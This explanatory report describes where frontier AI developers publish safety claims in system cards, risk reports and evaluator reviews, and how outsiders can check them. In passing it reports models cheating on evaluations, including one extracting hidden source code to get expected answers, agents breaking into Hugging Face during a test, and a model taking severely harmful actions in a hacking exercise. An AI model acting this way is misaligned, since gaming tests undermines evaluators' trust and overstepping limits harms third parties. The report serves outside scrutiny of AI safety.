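# Where Safety Claims About Frontier AI Models Are Documented, and How Outsiders Can Check Them

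## What a safety claim is and which documents carry it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These abilities could also help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and a model may do harmful things that nobody asked it to do. So developers test their models before release and publish their conclusions, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it.

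A safety claim is a statement that a given model, in a given configuration, has a certain level of danger or protection. Examples are "This model gives a novice no real help towards making a pathogen" and "our filters are very hard to get around". The claim usually takes one sentence, but the evidence for it may take a hundred pages, often in a different document and sometimes from a different organisation.

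### The parts of a claim

A complete safety claim has six parts: the model snapshot (one fixed version of the model), the state of its safeguards, the test, the result, the threshold with which the developer compares the result, and the conclusion.

The developer of a hypothetical model called Heron might write: "The 3 March snapshot of Heron, with its biology filter off, answered 41 of 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. Our threshold for concern is 60. We conclude that Heron gives no dangerous help in the laboratory." This statement is specific enough for readers to identify what they disagree with.

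If the claim omits the date, the 41 may belong to a version that the developer went on training for two months before release. If it omits the filter, readers can't tell whether Heron scored 41 only because the filter blocked half the questions, in which case someone who steals the model might get a score of 80 without the filter. Without the threshold, readers can't judge whether 41 is good or bad. Without the result, "below our threshold" could mean 41 or 59. If only the conclusion remains, the claim is "Heron is safe for biology", which is about all a launch announcement has room for.

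Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, also asks for a comparator and a statement of the risk that remains after safeguards. A comparator can greatly change how strict a threshold seems. If working biologists score 38 on Heron's questions, for example, a threshold of 60 looks lenient.

Real safety claims depend on the same details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable, the version for general use, has classifiers that detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos, which only vetted partners can use, lacks that safeguard. Mythos scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8. The claim "no better at hacking than Opus 4.8" is therefore true of Fable but false of Mythos,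 even though they have the same weights.

Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

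METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the 11.3-hour figure.

Turning a result into a label also loses information, and the label is what people repeat. Samadi's main example is the persuasion rating in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI rated the model "Medium", although its written persuasion only just crossed the line from low to medium risk and its spoken persuasion stayed low.

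### The documents

Six kinds of document carry most of this material.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Its own decision-makers, regulators, the public | A standing policy, with occasional revisions |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with text from outside evaluators | Researchers, business customers, journalists, regulators | At a model's release, with later corrections |
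| Risk report | The developer | Outside reviewers, regulators, the public | Periodically, not tied to one release |
| Outside evaluator's report | An organisation other than the developer | The public and the developer | Around release, or months later |
| Launch post | The developer | Customers and the press | On release day |
| Technical appendix | Whoever wrote the main document | Specialists who want to check or repeat the work | Usually with the main document |

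The safety framework sets the threshold. According to Samadi, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level in a category such as cybersecurity, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI's staff compile the results for an internal advisory group, which weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score. In its counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and commits to making a strong argument instead. Both frameworks contain the rules but not the results for particular models.

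Most of the tests and results are in the system card, but even a long card may take its conclusion from another document. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more an argument than a table of scores. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without anyone noticing. The seventh is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests as tests more often than Anthropic believes. Because the claims are numbered, a critic who disputes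 the "low" risk rating can identify which one fails.

"Outside evaluator's report" is the loosest of the six categories. METR alone published four quite different kinds between June and November 2026, and "METR evaluated it" could refer to any of them. Its GPT-5.6 Sol report described a test of a model. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days and wrote a summary that Anthropic printed in its own system card. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an argument, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

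Launch posts are the most widely read of these documents and the least detailed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a short paragraph on safety beside one on performance and refers readers to the system card for the rest. Such short summaries can mislead even when every word is accurate. In the launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour "low", while the current version of the card calls alignment risk "very low". Readers have to open the card to learn that the first rating describes how the model behaved in an automated assessment and the second describes how much danger Anthropic sees in deploying it.

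Appendices often contain the details someone else needs to repeat a test. For instance, the appendix to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card contains the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Nobody could rerun that test in the same way without the blocklist.

### From two pages to three hundred

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages. They were worried about bias. Researchers had shown that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women, and the products' documentation would not have warned buyers. Model cards were therefore meant to report results by group. The paper included two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs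 and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a template with nine sections, which already included fields for the model version, metrics and evaluation data. It also included "decision thresholds", meaning cut-off scores such as the one at which a classifier labels a comment toxic, not the danger thresholds of today's safety frameworks, which came later.

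A short form suits a model with one job, but *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Products also came to include more than a single model. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. For example, the AI Research Center (2026), in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, describes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a router that directs requests to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller models as fallbacks. GPT-5 therefore had no single model for a model card to describe.

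The documents also got longer. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) cites the technical reports for GPT-4 and Llama 2, which can exceed 50 pages, as examples of dense documentation. The table of contents of the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists sections up to page 316. Several studies have tried to measure whether the extra pages make claims easier to check.

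Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" inconsistently. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later, in the same list of corrections, it referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card". Google mostly uses "model card", the older name. The title is a poor guide to what a document contains, so this report uses "system card" for both.

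### Traceable, reproducible, confirmed

Checking a safety claim can mean asking whether it is traceable, reproducible, or independently confirmed. A claim is traceable if a reader can locate the evidence for it. A result is reproducible if an outsider has enough information and access to obtain it again. A claim is independently confirmed if someone other than the developer has examined it and reached the same conclusion. A claim can meet any one of these standards and fail another, so they are not successive levels.

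A reader can trace Anthropic's "low" rating for Opus 5.5, at least in outline, from the card to the Risk Report and then to the numbered claims. Much of the argument concerns how the models behave inside Anthropic and how well the company's monitoring would catch misbehavior. Outsiders can read about that monitoring but cannot rerun it.

Heron shows how a reproducible result can leave a claim unconfirmed. Suppose anyone can download the 100 questions, run them and get 41. That would confirm the score, but it would not show whether troubleshooting questions measure dangerous help or whether 60 was a sensible threshold. The AI Research Center writes that reproducibility "is not proof that the procedure asked the right question."

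Independent scrutiny can also rest on evidence that the public never sees. For its November assessment, METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal information and could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's assessment of it.

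How much to trust an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's terms with the developer, including who controls publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

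External reviews are also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's report alone, so they could judge whether its argument followed from its evidence, but could not check that evidence at the source. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that external testing agreed with its own finding on AI research capabilities. METR, whose summary appears in that card, notes that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Both statements can be true, but together they do not certify compliance with those thresholds.

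### Why several documents can be better than one

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies and found that no single form serves every reader equally well, which is a reason for developers not to put everything in one place. A report that suits an AI researcher will be hard for most other people to follow, and a file that satisfies a compliance officer may be little use to an engineer deploying the model.

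Publishing a separate report can also protect an evaluator by giving it control of the text from start to finish. METR drafted the summary of its Opus 5.5 tests, but Anthropic had the chance to edit it before METR signed off on the final version. That arrangement may be perfectly good, but it gave METR less control than a report of its own would have. Some evidence cannot go into any public document because parts of it could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives this as a reason for showing it to evaluators instead.

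The AI Research Center recommends separate records for the model, the system and each evaluation, with references that name exact versions. It concedes that a single document is easier to publish and navigate, but objects that a change in one layer can invalidate another. If a developer swaps the model behind an unchanged product, the old test results may no longer apply, and a reader of a single document might never notice.

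That seems right, so the references are what to examine. A reader who starts from one sentence in a launch post should be able to trace it to the model snapshot, safeguards, test, result and threshold behind it, even after the developer has revised the documents in between.

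## Where each major developer publishes its safety evidence

Frontier developers have no common archive for their safety evidence and no standard format for presenting it. To find what is public about a model, readers first have to learn where and how its developer publishes.

### Anthropic: a card for each release and a periodic report

Anthropic released its latest flagship on 9 November 2026 as a single model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The launch post is *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic writes a new system card for each version. The November card was the third for this line in about five months, after one in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and one on 1 September for version 5.1.

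*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of these cards, keeps the card's section numbers, so it can serve as a guide to the card. Section 2 reports the tests relevant to Anthropic's safety framework, including METR's findings on the model's capabilities. Sections 3 to 5 cover hacking, safeguards, and how safely the model behaves as an agent.

Anthropic publishes its Risk Report on a different timetable. It issues one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The contents list of the February edition ends at page 102. The August report covers events up to 15 July, almost four months before Fable 5.2 came out. Section 2.4 of the November card updates the argument, and Mowshowitz calls that section a "delta", meaning a list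 of changes to an earlier assessment. Readers therefore need both documents to get the whole argument about Fable 5.2's alignment.

Some disclosures have no natural place in a system card, such as those about unreleased models, which would not normally get one. In the August report, Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. It calls the new model Model 2 and does not plan to release it.

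Another disclosure, in section 4, concerns an eleven-month failure that was not specific to any one release. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, called this the most serious thing in the report. Most other coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

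Mowshowitz writes in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that he was wrong to be sceptical of periodic reports. He found almost all of the report's 186 pages meaningfully new, and some of it alarming. His approval assumes that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

Anthropic also publishes relevant material in stand-alone posts, such as its October post on independent evaluators. Readers who open only the card and the Risk Report would miss these posts.

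### OpenAI: a website of cards, addenda and updates

OpenAI keeps its system cards on a separate site, the Deployment Safety Hub. The front page, *Deployment safety*, lists all new documents together. In autumn 2026, eight consecutive entries were three system cards, three addenda, one model card and one "update".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its safety documents are typical. The first was a pre-release post about OpenAI's preparations. It included a safety claim about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into that platform for sharing AI models during a cybersecurity test. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI promised more details of its safety testing in the system card at launch.

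On release day, OpenAI published a safety overview as a web post. The same text forms section 1 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so a reader who has finished the post can skip to section 2 of the card. According to the overview, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The section on that simulation starts on page 32 of OpenAI's PDF of the card. Alignment and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning) take up pages 20 to 70, and the assessment against OpenAI's danger thresholds comes after them.

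The card also describes test conditions that change what a score means. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse) without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. But it tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. Comparing scores from the two sets of tests would therefore mean comparing the model alone with the model plus added protections.

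OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, is more fragmented. Published on 17 November, it consists of at least twenty web pages, one for each section or subsection, with a link to a PDF of the whole. Critics can link directly to a disputed test, but the pages are harder to cite by name because three of them are titled "Additional informational assessments", one each on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The page on "blocker deception" also has a faulty canonical address, the hidden field that gives software the page's permanent link. It points to the reader's own computer, so a reference manager that used it would save a useless link.

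OpenAI does not always give a new model its own system card. It documented GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI documented GPT-6 Luna in an appendix added to Astra's card on 22 September, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and in an addendum on 29 October. A search for "GPT-6 Luna system card" might turn up any of these.

ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded in September 2026 that OpenAI's general safety page had lost several links to system cards and gained a "Load more" button. It rated the change low severity, which seems fair as long as the cards remain on the hub.

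OpenAI's cards have tended to be shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz called an earlier OpenAI card stingy, contrasting it with Anthropic's "giant doorstops." Astra's card is longer, at about 28,000 words.

### Google: a short card in front of a long report

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September in a post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, which described the model as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A second post with the same main title announced its general availability on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Two hours later, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes its approach to safety and security for the model. The model card is also dated 13 October.

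Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, publishes its main safety evidence in separate safety reports. According to its frontier safety page, these contain the full results of its evaluations, and its model cards summarise them. The report for Argon is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages.

The report's contents list is detailed enough to help readers find specific evidence. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks start on page 21, cybersecurity on page 33 and harmful manipulation on page 40. Each of these parts has a subsection on independent external testing. Google states its findings in two headings, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" on page 74 and, on page 76, that some parts of that research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The key assumptions behind Google's assessment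 of loss of control, the danger that people could no longer restrain a model, are listed from page 86. That list is a good place to start for readers looking for claims to challenge.

The corresponding document for the previous generation was Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It covered four areas where Google thought severe risks were most likely, plus an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google has since changed the title, so a search for Argon's "Frontier Safety Framework Report" may miss the newer document. The thresholds are in a separate document, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

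Google has the tidiest index. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 53 cards on one page, from the first Gemini to robotics models. Some cards are less complete than the list suggests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for instance, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about known limitations.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta publishes a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark, its current line of models. Samadi examines it alongside cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. He asks whether an outsider can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. Where an outsider can't, he argues, the public gets a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace that judgement to the record behind the decision.

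Meta also releases new versions quickly. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection of condensed model cards, dates Muse Spark 1.2 to August 2026 and Muse Spark 1.3 to September. Readers should check which version Meta tested before applying a result from the Safety & Preparedness Report to the current product.

xAI publishes compact PDFs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and then measures dangerous capabilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) used the same two main categories of risk, which gives readers some basis for comparing the two generations. xAI has released newer models since April, including Grok 4.6 in August.

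DeepSeek has the weakest earlier record. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares seven developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. For biology and chemistry, it lists more than ten evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, on pages 88 to 103 of the model's card, and "None" for DeepSeek's R1. The Free Systems collection includes DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro, from August 2026, which shows that DeepSeek published some documentation for it, but not that the company ran tests of this kind.

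### The inventory

| Developer | Document | Date, length and format | What readers can find there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026; numbered sections | Tests of this model, METR's findings, changes to the alignment argument |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | 14 August 2026; 186 pages | The argument across models, Model 2, the eleven-month gap in biological filters |
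| Anthropic | Launch post for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026; web page | A short section on safety and alignment |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card | 3 September 2026, with changes to 29 September; web edition and PDF, about 28,000 words | Test results and conditions, alignment, monitorability, threshold assessment |
| OpenAI | Safety overview of GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026; web post | The text of the card's first section |
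| OpenAI | Post on preparing Astra | Before release; web post | The claim about the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI | Addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026; web pages and PDF | Tests of a newer model under Astra's name |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon model card | 13 October 2026; structured overview | A summary of the evaluations |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | October 2026; PDF, more than 90 pages | Detailed assessments, external testing, key assumptions |
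| Google | Safety post by Dragan and Popa | 13 October 2026; blog post | Google's approach, for general readers |
| Meta | Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report | 2026; separate report | Meta's own safety assessment |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 system card | 7 April 2026; PDF | Malicious use, loss of control, three dangerous capabilities |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro documentation | August 2026; model card | The material behind the summary by Free Systems |

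Evidence about these models also appears outside the developers' sites. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came out in the evaluator's newsletter on 2 December, fifteen days after OpenAI released the model.

### Missing and late cards

The best-known gaps date from spring 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and promoted it as its most capable model, but published no model card with it. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google said a report was forthcoming.

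The card arrived some weeks after the launch, and one AI governance expert called it meagre. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a more complete report would come "once per model family". The expert worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions it had trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

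By May, Google had written its policy into the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025): it would publish the next detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. This has some logic, since a preview may change before its final release and a long report on it could soon be out of date. But people were already using the preview, and any harm it did would matter as much as harm from the final release.

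OpenAI published no card with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was "not a frontier model" and so did not need one. Meta published a card for Llama 4 that spring, but Fortune found it similar in length and detail to Google's belated one, and safety experts criticised it too.

For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's reason was how it classified the release. Google gave a similar reason for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's index has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but not for 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experiment, according to a footnote. Developers choose these labels themselves, so a company that promises to document "frontier models" or "generally available models" also decides which models the promise covers.

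The index also doesn't show whether a card came out on time. It gives a single "published or updated" date for each card, so an update overwrites the original date. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entry is dated 27 June 2025, so a researcher can't tell from it that the model had no card for its first weeks, or that a card had existed since April.

In 2026 Google's fuller safety reports lagged behind its model cards. In July, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still offered only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro, dated November 2025, though Google had since issued cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. That would fit a policy of one detailed report per model family, if Google counts all three models as one family. Readers have to decide how much of the November evidence still applies to the later models.

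Argon's documents, by contrast, came out with the general release, thirteen days after the first announcement. Until then, the public had Google's description of an impressive model but not the safety evidence. OpenAI also announced Astra before releasing its card, though it had at least published a post about its preparations. It seems harsh to call either card late, but journalists write much of their coverage when a company announces a model, and they may have no card to consult then.

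OpenAI now documents much smaller releases than GPT-4.1. Recent entries on its hub include cards for an image generator and a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. A model like GPT-4.1 would now fit among them, however OpenAI classified it.

### What happened when someone lined up the cards

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models in the first days of September 2026. James Campsie, Andy Hall and a co-author who writes as "wisdom" tried to make the releases comparable by fitting the most useful parts of each model's documentation onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They described the idea in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026) and published the results through Free Systems, their newsletter project.

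The collection includes 22 model and system cards, which total about 476,000 words, along with supporting pages. Reading the cards at 250 words a minute would take about 32 hours, so few people outside the field will read the whole set. The reported average of 30,700 words per system card doesn't match these totals, which work out to about 21,600 words per card. Perhaps the higher average leaves out the shorter documents that developers call model cards.

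The cards' differences in content are a bigger problem than their length. Some are mostly about capabilities, while others give far more space to safety tests or the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable, because they may have used different subsets of the questions, different tools or different amounts of reasoning time.

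Some rows of a table comparing developers' safety evidence could not be completed, such as the one for manipulation. Google gives manipulation about fifteen pages in the Argon report, twice as many as cybersecurity, and xAI assesses it in the Grok 4.20 card. OpenAI rated persuasion when it released GPT-4o, but the categories it tracks in its GPT-6.2 card are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's entry would be blank because of a choice about what to track, but readers could easily take the blank for a sign of safety or of negligence.

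Claims about alignment are even harder to compare. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk is an absolute judgement. Even if both are correct, a reader can't tell from them whether Astra or Fable is better aligned.

Comparisons within one company can also fail. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models did so well that the tests no longer distinguished between them. That is a sensible reason to retire a test, but dropping these two ended the only series of results that a reader could have followed over time. Campsie and colleagues make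 the same point about capability benchmarks.

They set out to read the model cards closely, but one of their comparisons needs a correction. They write that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any extensive model card. xAI had published a card for Grok 4 a year earlier and one for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, with separate sections on malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. The statement may be defensible if "extensive" sets a high bar, but a reader could easily think that xAI had published no model cards before August.

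The finished collection at Free Systems has 28 entries from nine developers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have separate entries, which is reasonable because their safeguards differ. Anthropic covers both in one system card, however, so the number of entries is not the number of source documents. Astra's entry opens with a capability rating of 99 and a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games.

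The summaries show quickly which developers report what, but they are only a starting point for checking a safety claim. Mowshowitz's reviews are much longer, often book-length according to Campsie and colleagues, who admire them but also take the need for such reviews as a sign of how hard the underlying documents have become to follow.

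## How one document relies on another, and what happens when one changes

Most system cards rely on earlier documents. A developer that has already argued at length that its models are safe has little reason to repeat the argument with each release, so it cites the old document. But the citation supports the new safety claim only if the old argument applies to the new model and nothing has since undermined or altered the old document.

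### From the Opus 5.5 card to the August Risk Report

Anthropic supports its "low" rating for the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, with a citation of this kind. The citation refers to the eight numbered claims in section 2 of the August Risk Report, where Anthropic argues for them over more than sixty pages. The left column below paraphrases the claims, and the right column lists ways a later model could undermine each one.

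| Claim in the August Risk Report | What could be different for a later model |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | It may be better at hiding what it does |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Its bad behaviour may be more frequent or more serious |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | New training may have introduced some |
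| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low | Different situations may set it off |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | People may use the model where the safeguards don't apply |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same |
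| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | New abilities may open new routes to harm |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately is low | Someone may have tampered with the new training run |

Some of these claims back up others. If a model has a dangerous flaw that nobody knew about, Claim 3 or Claim 4 has failed, and the safeguards in Claims 5 and 6 have to catch the problem. Those safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive flaws, and Anthropic covers this case in less than a page. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on Claim 3.

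Anthropic gives twelve pages and four sub-claims to Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely. So does the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the models' behaviour. Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how Anthropic trained the covered models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Each sub-claim is weaker than Claim 3, but together they could make a strong case for it if they are reasonably independent, which they may not be. Anthropic knows its earlier models partly through its own tests, so a blind spot in those tests could weaken both the argument from experience and the argument from the current assessment.

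Two of the four sub-claims are specific to particular models because they depend on each model's training and test results. Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 separately, so applying these sub-claims to it requires new evidence, not just a citation. The claims about safeguards transfer more easily because Anthropic can use the same monitoring and security for both models.

The report's misalignment section mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. All other models share about one page, under the heading "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". Opus 5.5 came out two months after the report's coverage date of 15 July. The section's contents list has a "Looking forward" page but no heading for a rule on how the finding applies to later models. Earlier Anthropic reports had such a rule. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic dealt with this problem by updating the argument in that model's own card.

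Nobody outside Anthropic had published a full review of the argument when the Opus 5.5 card came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. METR's review followed on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

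METR therefore agreed with the rating but disagreed with much of the case for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in a heading that METR "Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A shorter summary might leave out the questions about methodology, which matter more for Opus 5.5 than the low rating does. If the July models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to do great harm, their low rating is less reassuring with every more capable model.

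The review was also limited. It drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with the speed-up of AI research, so "METR reviewed the August report" can refer to either of two reviews with quite different levels of scrutiny.

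### When a new model inherits an old finding

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the approach to safety mitigations for the new models as "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. A reader who wants to know how OpenAI protected GPT-5.2 may therefore need three documents: the December update, the GPT-5.1 card of 12 November, and the GPT-5 card of 7 August, to which the GPT-5.1 card is an addendum. "Largely" implies that something changed, but the reader has to compare the cards to find out what.

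OpenAI makes only a modest claim in this sentence, that its approach, meaning the kinds of safeguards it uses, carries over to GPT-5.2. If the filters work the same way as before, OpenAI has little reason to describe them again. But it promises nothing about results, so the sentence isn't evidence that the safeguards work equally well on GPT-5.2. A filter that reliably recognises dangerous answers from one model might miss some from a successor that words them differently, and only a test on the successor would show this.

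Anthropic has carried over conclusions as well, usually by comparing a new model with a more capable one. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks from deploying it remained low. Anthropic had described the overall risk for Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" in a separate risk update in April. Readers of the Opus 4.8 card need that update to judge the comparison.

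The July card for Claude Opus 5 followed the same pattern. Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. Three weeks later, the August Risk Report, which deals mainly with Model 2 and Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5, raised Anthropic's overall rating to "low". The new rating covers Anthropic's models together, so it doesn't automatically replace the one for Fable 5. But the Opus 5 card predates this change, so anyone reading it after August should ask whether "very low" is still the right starting point.

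These comparisons work well for claims about capabilities, because if a strong model can't automate research, a weaker one presumably can't either. They are less reliable for claims about behaviour. When Anthropic rebuilt a hacking exercise that had gone wrong with Mythos 5, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for both Opus 5 and the later Mythos 5.1. A new model can also behave worse than its predecessor. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, the model before it. METR warns that its setup and its methods for detecting cheating differed between the two, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

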